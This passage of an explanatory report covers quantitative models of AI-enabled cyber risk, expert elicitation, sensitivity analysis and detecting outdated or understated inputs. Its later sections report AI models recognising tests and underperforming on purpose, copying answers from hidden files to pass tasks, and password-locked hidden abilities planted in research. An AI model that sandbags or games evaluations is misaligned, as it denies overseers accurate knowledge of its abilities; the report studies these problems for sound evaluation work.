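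The system had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones. Counting the solved tasks would have put it at level 5, and using the hardest solved task would have put it at level 41. SaferAI's method gives a level between the two, but the choice of method has a large effect on the result.

| | Cybench | BountyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best result used | Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 20 tasks | Codex CLI with o3, 5 tasks |
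| State of the art, simulated experts | task 19 of 42 | task 14 of 47 |
| State of the art, human experts | task 11 of 42 | task 13 or 16 of 47 |
| Saturation | task 38 of 42 | task 47 of 47 |

One entry in the table is uncertain because the appendix contradicts itself. Its text ranks the human experts' BountyBench task 13th, just below the level of 14, but one of its tables ranks the task 16th. If the appendix table is right, SaferAI's rule would have selected task 3, and the published level for the human experts is too high.

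SaferAI acknowledges errors in both directions. The o3 result counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which slightly overstates the system's ability. But the BountyBench leaderboard was already outdated when SaferAI first used it. It had no results for newer models, and SaferAI thinks this probably made its estimate of AI's effect too low.

Both levels describe the results available in October 2025, more than a year ago, and shouldn't be used to represent current systems. An analyst using the risk models today would need new benchmark scores, preferably for each task. If the best systems now solve both benchmarks completely, the saturation level applies, and the risk models' output is only a lower bound to use in a wider assessment.

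### The results at the two levels

At the October 2025 level, estimated total risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. At saturation, estimated total risk was significantly higher than at the October 2025 level.

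The increase need not be steady. In the simulated experts' responses, current AI couldn't help much with sophisticated attacks to sabotage a large electricity network, but a system able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. The human experts expected a similar jump in the chance of getting into a small company's network, with little change before and after it. An old score has little effect on the estimate where risk changes little with the score, but if the jump lies between the old score and the current one, even a small error can make the estimate miss most of the risk.

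No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios. SaferAI calculated each factor's share of the increase on a log scale, as with the doublings above. If AI doubles the number of groups and quadruples the chance of success, the total rises eightfold, or by three doublings. Two of the three come from the chance of success, so its share is two thirds.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But SaferAI also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges often had a long tail of high values, whereas the simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical.

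This can lower the average even if the best guess goes up. For quantities such as the number of actors, SaferAI uses a distribution with a mean of

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

An estimate with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40 has a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the most likely value to 11, but gives a range of 8 to 15, the mean falls to 11.2. This is a 17% fall, even though the most likely value has risen by 10%. Analysts who compare a baseline with an AI estimate should check that both ranges allow for the same kinds of extreme outcome.

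Other simplifications probably make the estimates too high. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities and that defences stay the same. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from getting any help, the AI-related increase in risk could be about half as large. SaferAI left these effects out because attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading models and would probably adopt AI faster than defenders, but both assumptions can also go out of date.

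### Human and simulated experts

In the one scenario that both simulated and human experts estimated, their probabilities agreed well, differing by no more than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The estimated increase in total risk could differ by a factor of more than ten.

Moderate disagreements can produce such a gap because the inputs are multiplied together. If one panel's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are each 54% lower than the other's, its total is 0.46³, or about a tenth, of the other's. If all three are 70% lower, its total is about 1/37 of the other's. Small differences in the probabilities can also matter, since six probabilities that are each 6% lower make the product 31% lower.

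SaferAI concludes that the simulated experts may be systematically underestimating total risk, which matters for the eight scenarios that have no human estimates. But there are no measured outcomes to show which panel is right, and human experts can also overestimate what AI adds, as they did in the wet-lab trial. Multiplying the simulated results by ten would assume that the human panel is right and that the gap is the same for phishing and espionage as for ransomware.

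Both panels also made mistakes. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to raise, and another gave the same estimate for every level of ability. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. Updating an old test score could therefore lower the estimated risk because of noise in the estimates.

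SaferAI warns against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and considers the models more useful for comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. An error that multiplies every scenario by the same amount doesn't distort these comparisons, but an outdated test score may, because the scenarios respond differently to AI's abilities. The risk in a scenario that looks unimportant at the October 2025 level may jump soon afterwards.

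### Asking for the total directly

In an online discussion of the work, a critic argued that it would be better to show cybersecurity experts everything known about a new model and ask them directly for the expected annual damage. Benchmark scores are only a small part of what is known about the latest models. Experts estimating total damage can also account for effects that a fixed formula leaves out. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals may try it, and victims may then invest heavily in defence. The critic thought that leaving out such effects could cause far larger errors than poor estimates of individual steps.

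SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about, and that older research on expert elicitation supports splitting a problem into parts. When asked for a total, experts may each have a different attack in mind without realising it. A total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it is less useful for deciding which defences to improve. SaferAI conceded that the benefit of better answers to narrow questions might be lost when the formula combines those answers.

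The critic doubted that easier agreement was an advantage, arguing that if experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that some of the disagreement might arise only because experts read the question differently.

Murray and colleagues had already set out similar arguments on both sides. They add that someone estimating the chance that a whole stage of an attack succeeds can draw on experience of how often it succeeds by any route, whereas a detailed model will miss some routes. Risk models often include a small extra probability for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero in theirs. If the listed routes give a 2% chance of success and the unlisted ones add another 1%, the model understates the 3% total by a third.

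Direct expert estimates and formulas are both vulnerable to outdated inputs. In the biosecurity survey, the experts' overall estimate of 0.3% depended on an assumption about AI's abilities that was already false, which came to light only because the experts also answered a separate question about that ability. In a formula, such an error multiplies through every factor that depends on it, but an analyst can see where it entered and replace the old value. Correcting a direct estimate requires asking the experts again. Jackson and colleagues recommend probabilistic networks of the kind SaferAI uses partly because analysts can update them as new evidence arrives.

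Analysts can also use each method to check the other. If experts put the total at $100 million and the formula gives $10 million, the gap probably comes from a missing effect, a shared error in the inputs or a difference in what the experts had in mind. SaferAI wanted to use direct estimates in this way to calibrate its detailed models, but had not yet done so because the experts had limited time and paying them was expensive.

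## Sensitivity checks and what they miss

In the risk model, 100 groups each make 5 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success and causes $1 million of harm if it succeeds. Expected harm is therefore $10 million a year, and the developer's limit is $50 million. Whether this margin looks safe in a sensitivity check depends heavily on which inputs the analyst changes and by how much.

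### One input at a time

In the simplest check, the analyst changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their entered values. Doubling any one of the four inputs gives $20 million, well under the limit, so the system looks safe.

This check is easy to interpret, because any change in the result must come from the one input that changed. It correctly shows what happens if exactly one input is wrong. But if each input can be either at its entered value or twice as high, there are 16 combinations, and the check covers only the first two rows of this table:

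| Inputs doubled | Combinations | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $10 million |
| One | 4 | $20 million |
| Two | 6 | $40 million |
| Three | 4 | $80 million |
| All four | 1 | $160 million |

Five of the 16 combinations exceed the limit, and the check includes none of them. The average over all 16 is $50.6 million.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to explain what is missed when inputs are varied one at a time. If three inputs each vary over a range, their possible combinations form a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. If a shared error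 made every input too low, the true values would lie in one of the untested corners.

Changing one input at a time is enough for a linear model, in which each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. However, Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third used this method, while fewer than one in ten had a clearly linear model.

The four-factor formula isn't linear either, so it is a mistake to treat the largest single result, $20 million, as the worst case.

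### Several inputs at once

An analyst can also change several inputs at once, either by testing a few chosen combinations or by running a Monte Carlo simulation. In the simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a distribution of results instead of a single number.

The distribution of expected harm depends on whether the inputs move together, even if their ranges stay the same. Suppose each of the four inputs could be anywhere from half to twice its entered value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the computer draws the four values independently, expected harm exceeds $50 million in about 2% of the draws. If all four always rise and fall together, it exceeds that amount in 21%.

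According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But estimating how each pair of inputs is related takes a lot of work, since 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45. These estimates may also be so uncertain that including them doesn't improve the model.

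If several inputs come from the same test score, the analyst can save work by varying the score and recalculating everything that depends on it. This accounts for errors in the score, but not for other shared errors, such as the same misjudgement by all the experts.

### Which input causes the spread

After a simulation, the analyst may want to know which input to measure better. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the result among the inputs. The first-order index of an input *X*ᵢ is

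*S*ᵢ = Var(E(*Y* | *X*ᵢ)) / Var(*Y*)

where *Y* is the result. To calculate the numerator, the analyst fixes *X*ᵢ at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, repeats this for the other values of *X*ᵢ and takes the variance of those averages. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of *X*ᵢ.

If the 16 combinations above are equally likely, the average expected harm is $33.75 million with 100 groups and $67.5 million with 200. The variance of these two averages is 285, and the variance of all 16 results is 1,343, so the index for the number of groups is 285 / 1,343, or 21%. The other three inputs have the same index, so the four add up to 85%. The remaining 15% comes from interactions between the inputs. For example, doubling the number of groups adds $10 million if the other inputs are at their entered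 values, but $80 million if they have all doubled.

The total-order index includes an input's interactions:

*T*ᵢ = E(Var(*Y* | all inputs except *X*ᵢ)) / Var(*Y*)

*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) interprets an input's total-order index as the share of the output's variance that would remain if one could fix every other input. In the example, the index is 29% for each input. If an input's index is close to zero, its exact value within the range hardly matters.

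These indices can't show whether the input values are too high or too low. If there are three times as many groups as the analyst thinks, every result triples. The index's numerator and denominator both grow ninefold, so the index stays at 21%. An input that the analyst treats as certain gets an index of zero. If the 2% chance of success is outdated but the analyst enters it without a range, an analyst following the indices would spend the research budget on the other three inputs.

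The usual interpretation also requires independent inputs. If all four inputs always move together, learning one reveals the other three, so each has a first-order index of 100% and the four add up to 400%. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) points out that the method allows linked inputs to be treated as a group. To avoid this problem, an analyst could group everything inferred from the same test score and calculate one index for the group.

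### Break-even values

Break-even analysis starts from the limit and asks how wrong the inputs would have to be to reach it. The limit is 5 times the estimate, so if only one input is wrong, it must be 5 times too low. That would mean 500 groups, 25 attempts per group, a 10% chance of success or $5 million of harm per success. If *n* inputs are too low by the same factor, each needs to be too low by only 5^(1/*n*):

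| Inputs that are too low | True value as a multiple of the entered value |
|---|---|
| One | 5.0 |
| Two | 2.2 |
| Three | 1.7 |
| All four | 1.5 |

Being 5 times too low is a large error for a single input, but a shared source could easily make all four inputs 1.5 times too low, which is a modest error for each. For comparison, a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's measured success rate on buffer overflows 14-fold.

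Break-even analysis doesn't require the analyst to choose a range, so a badly chosen range can't distort the answer. But a break-even value for one input holds only if the other inputs are right. If there are really 200 groups that each make 10 attempts, expected harm is already $40 million, and the break-even chance of success falls from 10% to 2.5%. The analysis also doesn't show how likely the inputs are to be that far off. The analyst needs separate evidence about each input to judge that.

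### Bounds instead of single values

An analyst can enter a lowest and a highest value for each input without being able to say how likely different values are. Multiplying the four lowest values gives the lowest possible result, and multiplying the four highest gives the highest. If the highest result is under the limit, so is the result for every other combination within the ranges, whether or not the inputs are linked.

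The drawback is that the highest result may be very unlikely. If every input could be up to twice its entered value, the upper bound is $160 million, whether or not the inputs are independent. Reaching it would take four separate large errors if they are independent, whereas one shared error could be enough.

Floor-level inputs cause a different problem because they have no upper bound. If a test shows only that the chance of success is at least 2%, the only certain upper bound is 100%, which gives an expected harm of $500 million. Test failures can lower this bound if each test run represents one real attempt. Ten failures in ten runs leave a chance of success of up to 26%, which lowers the upper bound on expected harm to $130 million.

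### A range around an outdated value

All methods that use ranges share a weakness. Suppose the analyst lets each input vary by 25% in either direction and tries every combination. The results range from $3.2 million (0.75⁴ × $10 million) to $24.4 million (1.25⁴ × $10 million), all less than half the limit.

But suppose the analyst took the 2% chance of success from tests of an older AI system, and the chance is now 6%. Suppose also that there are 200 groups instead of 100. Expected harm is then 200 × 5 × 0.06 × $1 million, or $60 million. The check could not have produced this figure, because its ranges stopped at 2.5% and 125 groups.

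If the computer draws the inputs independently and evenly from these ranges, the results typically differ from $10 million by only about $3 million. A reader could wrongly conclude from this narrow spread that the risk is well understood. Running a million draws instead of a thousand would estimate the spread more precisely, but the ranges would still be wrong.

Some analysts may also prefer a narrow range. Saltelli and colleagues, citing the economist Edward Leamer, warn that honest input ranges can produce a very wide result, which may tempt modellers to adjust the inputs until the output looks more acceptable. An advocate who wants to show that a danger is possible has the opposite incentive, because a wider range makes an alarming upper result easier to obtain. Saltelli and colleagues want someone to check whether the ranges are too narrow or too wide when a model informs policy.

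### Setting the range from age and direction

A better range takes into account how old the input is and in which direction it is probably wrong. For an outdated input, the range could run

from *x* × (1 + *g*_low)^*a* to *x* × (1 + *g*_high)^*a*

where *x* is the entered value, *a* is its age in years, and *g*_low and *g*_high are the slowest and fastest plausible yearly growth rates. If someone counted the 100 groups 18 months ago and their number grows by 0% to 60% a year, there are now between 100 and 202. If the count is three years old, there could be as many as 410. The growth rate can also be negative, for example if victims' defences have improved faster than the attackers' tools.

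To get a range for an understated input, the analyst divides the recorded value by the highest and lowest plausible reporting shares. If a register shows 5 attempts per group and captures 40% to 80% of them, the true number is between 6.25 and 12.5, a range that excludes the recorded value. For a floor-level input, the recorded value is the lower end of the range, and the upper end has to come from other evidence.

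The table applies these rules to the $10 million model, using invented growth rates and reporting shares. The range for the chance of success allows for both more capable AI and better defences.

| Input | Entered value | Problem | Range of ±25% | Range from age and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 18 months old | 75–125 | 100–202 |
| Attempts per group | 5 | Some go unreported | 3.75–6.25 | 6.25–12.5 |
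| Chance of success | 2% | Older AI system and defences | 1.5–2.5% | 1–5% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | None known, recent survey | $0.75–1.25 million | $0.8–1.2 million |
| **Expected harm** | **$10 million** | | **$3.2–24.4 million** | **$5–152 million** |

With the new ranges, the developer can no longer claim that the risk is under the $50 million limit. It hasn't shown that the risk is over the limit either, since much of the resulting range lies below it. The most useful next step is probably to test the current AI system against current defences, because the chance of success has the widest range, with its highest value 5 times its lowest.

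These ranges are only as good as the growth rates and reporting shares behind them.

### Checks in published AI risk models

SaferAI's cyber risk report contains the most detailed uncertainty analysis of the AI risk models described here. In almost all of its nine scenarios, the range of possible total risk widened as the assumed AI ability rose from none to the October 2025 level and then to saturation. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts' estimates also gave increasing weight to extreme outcomes. The simulated experts' estimates did not, so the other eight scenarios, which rely on simulated experts alone, may understate how uncertain the risk from very capable AI is.

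SaferAI then looked for the source of the spread using Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the whole distribution of results changes, on average, once one input is known. It found that all four factors contributed to a similar degree, so better data on just one, such as the number of attackers, would leave much of the uncertainty in place.

This analysis takes its ranges from the experts, and some of those ranges may be too narrow or too wide. One would expect experts to be less sure, and so give wider ranges, when they disagree with the group. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the correlation between disagreement and range width averaged only 0.38, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Some experts may therefore have been consistently overconfident or underconfident.

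SaferAI also concedes that it often had to use baseline data more than a year old, which may not reflect the current situation. It responded by putting confidence intervals around its best estimates and having an expert review each model. The review might catch an outdated value, but an interval built around an outdated value helps only if it is wide enough to include the current one.

SaferAI compared the contributions of four factors, but the benchmark score, which each run treats as certain, is not one of them. An analyst who looked only at those four would miss an input that affects several of them at once. Comparing the October 2025 level with saturation is still a rough check on the score.

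Two models from 2026 used simpler checks. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) estimates the risk from AI agents, including a warehouse robot and a banking agent. It weakens their safeguards one at a time, which doesn't show what happens if two fail together. In its simulations, the robot's results varied more in absolute terms because uncertainty about an accident's severity multiplied a larger possible loss.

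*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) multiplied every coefficient in its model by a random number between 0.75 and 1.25. This tests more combinations, but the coefficients are assumptions rather than estimates from data, so there is no particular reason to think the true values lie within 25% of them.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues propose using probabilistic networks to find which inputs most affect whether a risk crosses a threshold, and how much each input could change before the risk crosses it. They describe how to build such a network but do not run the analysis. They also find that AI companies' own cyber thresholds are mostly yes-or-no cut-offs without probabilities. A company that compares a score with a cut-off could still ask how far off the score might be, but it has no estimate of harm to recalculate.

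Even a thorough sensitivity check can't prove that a risk model is right. Jackson and colleagues consider sensitivity analysis a partial substitute for testing a model against real outcomes, which do not yet exist for AI catastrophes. If a large change in an input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters less. If the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least consistent, though it could still be wrong.

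### When the calculation itself is wrong

The checks so far change the numbers and keep the formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability is really the probability of an event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The background theory may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetic mistake. If *X* is a catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound,

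P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

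A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, which put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as stronger evidence of safety than it is. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. The accelerator had been running for five years before two researchers pointed this out and corrected the estimate, which remained very low.

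Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in a calculation could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. But if the calculated probability is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher, so doubts about the calculation should raise the estimate. For the same reason, doubts about an argument that puts a probability close to 100% should lower the estimate.

Another objection is that the argument would forbid almost everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This works for pencils, but a practical difficulty remains when a mechanism is conceivable. The result depends on P(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the argument is flawed, and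 Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this risk is for the Large Hadron Collider, a later accelerator. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny risk estimate can't be trusted than for producing a better one.

The correction is less dramatic for most AI risk estimates because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, the probabilities of AI disaster under discussion are very far from tiny. For example, the biosecurity experts put the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. If there is a 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and the risk is 1.5% in that case, the total is 0.42%, which is 1.4 times the original estimate and nowhere near a thousand times higher.

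The same reasoning still matters for the $10 million model, because one flaw can affect all four inputs. Suppose the inputs are either right or, because of a shared flaw, all half their true values. If the probability of the flaw is *p*, expected harm in millions of dollars is

10 × (1 − *p*) + 160 × *p*

This reaches the $50 million limit when *p* is 27%. A developer who is 90% sure of the inputs calculates $25 million, which is under the limit. A developer who is only 70% sure calculates $55 million, which is over the limit even though the inputs are more likely to be right than wrong.

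Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a low estimate with independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest comparing several AI risk models with different assumptions. Agreement between the models is good evidence only if they don't share a weak point. Two models that use the same outdated benchmark score could produce similar estimates that are both too low.

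## Detecting outdated and understated inputs

A sensitivity check shows how much an error in an input would matter, but not whether the input is wrong. To find that out, an assessor has to trace each number to its source and, where possible, measure it again. Some checks need only documents, while others need access to the AI system or several years of records. Each check can find only some of the three faults.

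### A register of inputs

Risk models depend on assumptions, such as how often criminals attempt an attack and how well defences work. Modellers typically enter these when they build the model, and some later stop being true. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper proposed a system that records the assumptions behind each value, the evidence for them and the modellers' confidence in them. Whoever maintains the model can then see which values are affected by new information.

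In the $10 million model, the entry for the 2% chance of success might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Chance of success per attempt: 2% |
| Model version | Model A, released in January 2026 |
| Test date | February 2026 |
| Test result | Solved 14 of 40 hacking exercises |
| Elicitation effort | One attempt per exercise, 2 million tokens, no web browser |
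| Source | Developer's system card, second version; five experts converted the score into 2% |
| Assumptions supported | Criminals have no better AI than Model A; defences are as they were in February |
| Confidence | Low |

An assessor who reads this entry in November 2026 can see signs of two faults. Model A is ten months old, so criminals may well have something better by now. The low elicitation effort also suggests that 14 is a minimum. But the assessor can't tell from the entry whether the input is understated. The entry would look the same if Model A had recognised the test and held back, or if the developer had left its best run out of the system card.

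Analysts need to check what period a document covers and whether it has changed since publication. thezvi points out that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events only up to 15 July, so dating its findings to August makes them look newer than they are. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a corrected chart of scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic replaced scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private one and disclosed that the model's training had drawn on the public set, so the original chart may have overstated the model's ability.

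The register records the test result separately from the assumptions it supports because the two are easy to confuse. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Picking the right answer from the list does not show that someone could have recalled it. Similarly, finding errors planted in laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help someone work out why a real experiment failed.

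A register also preserves earlier doubts about a test. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) found that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called one of its biology tests saturated and no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, the company said they were below the test's threshold and did not mention the earlier warning.

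### When to update an entry

The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. Most thought that changes in the evidence should prompt updates, rather than a fixed schedule alone. Jackson and colleagues give four plausible triggers: the release of a much more capable model, a newly documented attack campaign, new capability evaluation results, and the failure of a core assumption. Modellers who follow only a fixed schedule may update too rarely when things change fast and waste effort when little has changed.

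The first trigger can miss progress that comes in small steps, just as a baseline that moves with each release can hide growing uplift. The assessor should therefore compare each new release with the model in the register, not with its predecessor. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi worries about this pattern in Anthropic's biology tests, where each new model does modestly better. thezvi is not convinced that the company's method would catch a sudden advance in time.

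The other triggers depend on someone noticing the change and telling the assessor. The workshop suggested watching threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI models, but AI companies hold those logs and outsiders may not be able to see them. Participants also worried that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up. It is therefore sensible to also set a deadline for the next review, in case no trigger fires.

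### Repeating an old test

The most direct way to find an outdated test score is to run the same test on a current model. If the assessor changes the harness at the same time, however, it is unclear whether a higher score comes from the model or the harness. Running both models with both harnesses separates the two. Continuing the invented example:

| | Old harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
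| Model A (January) | 14 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Model B (October) | 22 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

With the old harness, Model B solves 8 more exercises than Model A, so the original score is outdated. The better harness adds 6 to Model A's score, so the original 14 was also a minimum. Changing both adds 17, which is more than 8 + 6, because Model B gains more from the new harness than Model A does. An assessor who updated the model but kept the old harness would have recorded 22 and missed 9 exercises that Model B solves with the new one.

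Having another team repeat an evaluation can show how much the result depends on who runs it. Stein-Perlman compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that this was because Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but allows that there may have been a good reason.

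The repeat can also overstate Model B's capability. If the exercises have been public since February, Model B may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts work. A repeat is also of little use if the test is saturated, and it won't detect a model that holds back every time.

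### Comparing independent measures

An assessor can't rerun a year of incidents, but two independent registers can give an estimate of how many are missing. Suppose one register lists 40 incidents, another lists 30, and 12 appear in both. The second register contains 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If the registers are independent, the second also contains about 30% of all incidents, so its 30 entries imply a total of

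40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two registers together list 58 different incidents, which leaves about 42 in neither.

Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two databases assumes that they collect incidents independently. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news reports, so an incident in one is more likely than average to be in the other. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Comparing a press-based register with police or insurance records would be better. Matching errors can also make the estimate too high. If the assessor recognises only 8 of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

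A disagreement between two measures of an AI system can also reveal a problem, though it doesn't show which figure is wrong. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold related to the acceleration of AI research. thezvi objected that METR had just estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic move about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Part of the disagreement may arise because METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two models close in ability. An assessor should check that both measures describe the same system, period and quantity before treating either as too low. If they do, averaging them is a poor solution, because one may be outdated.

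### Reading the records of runs

A score of 14 out of 40 doesn't show why the model failed the other 26 exercises. The assessor can find out by reading the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. Some failures have little to do with ability. Stein-Perlman mentions models that gave up too early or put a correct answer in the wrong format, problems that real users can fix.

Suppose the transcripts of Model A's 26 failures show that it refused 9 exercises, ran out of tokens on 6 and could not finish 3 because files were missing. It made a full attempt at the other 8 and got them wrong. The assessor also reads the 14 successes and finds that the model copied the answer from a hidden file in 2 of them. That leaves 12 real successes, 8 real failures and 20 exercises that give little evidence of the model's skill. Its true success rate could be between 30% (12/40) and 80% (32/40).

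If the assessor had read only the failures, every correction would have raised the score. Reviewing the successes can matter just as much. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR discounted successes that came from cheating.

Transcripts are good at revealing floor-level inputs, but they can reveal deliberate underperformance only if it shows in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by letting it understand that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the control runs. It may have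 answered honestly because it recognised the test, so its high scores are less reassuring than they seem.

### Auditing the test and the calculation

A model can score low because the test is flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which models repair real software. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved all 500 would score about 84% if the flawed test cases rejected its solutions to those 82.

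The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI audited ones that models often failed. Those problems are a good place to look for tests that are too strict, but an audit of them will mostly miss tests that are too lenient, which are more likely to be among the problems that models pass. Tests that are too strict lower scores, but OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training, which can raise scores.

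In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a reference answer normally lowers the score, because a model gets credit only if it makes the same mistake. If a model can solve 60% of the problems but a random 20% of the reference answers are wrong, it scores 48%. Analysts can't correct old FrontierMath scores by dividing them by 0.58, because some of the errors may not have turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the testers kept the models' answers, they can mark them again, but they have to rerun the models on any question that has changed.

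Missing files, unreliable tools and scoring rules that require details the task doesn't state also lower scores. Other flaws raise them, such as answer files the model can access or a version history that contains the fix. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly need to consider such loopholes, since models may have learned to exploit them during training.

Time horizons can be miscalculated even when the tasks are sound. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical method, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. An estimate that fell from 10 hours to 8 had been 25% too high. If the best models' horizons double every four months, they grow by 25% in about six weeks and eightfold in a year. An analyst who used the uncorrected figure for a year-old model would therefore still have underestimated current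 systems.

Even a full check of the tasks and transcripts can miss this kind of mistake. To find it, someone has to repeat the analysis from the raw results, preferably with separately written code.

### Planting a hidden ability

Testers usually can't know how much they have missed, because they don't know the model's true ability. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) solves this problem by using models with a known hidden ability. The researchers trained language models to do well on a task if the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise, then tried to bring out the ability without the password. For example, if a model scored 70% with the password and 10% without it, testers who raised the score without the password to 40% would have recovered half of the hidden ability.

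The researchers hid abilities either with ordinary password training or with a new method that added circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal activity behind an ability. They then tried to bring the abilities out with better prompts, steering (changing the model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning (further training on examples). Abilities hidden with the new method were harder to bring out.

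On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the real ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning revealed what the circuit-broken model could do. Combining techniques also seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible.

A prompt's success at revealing hidden skill on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. A team that had tested its prompts only on multiple-choice questions could have wrongly concluded that the prompts would also reveal hidden programming skill.

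The results can also improve the estimate after a failed test. In the earlier sandbagging example, with an even chance that the model had the ability and a 20% chance that it would then always hide it, repeated failures could not lower the first figure below 17%. Suppose fine-tuning uncovers hidden abilities 80% of the time. Repeated failures, including one after fine-tuning, could then lower the chance to

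(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 4%

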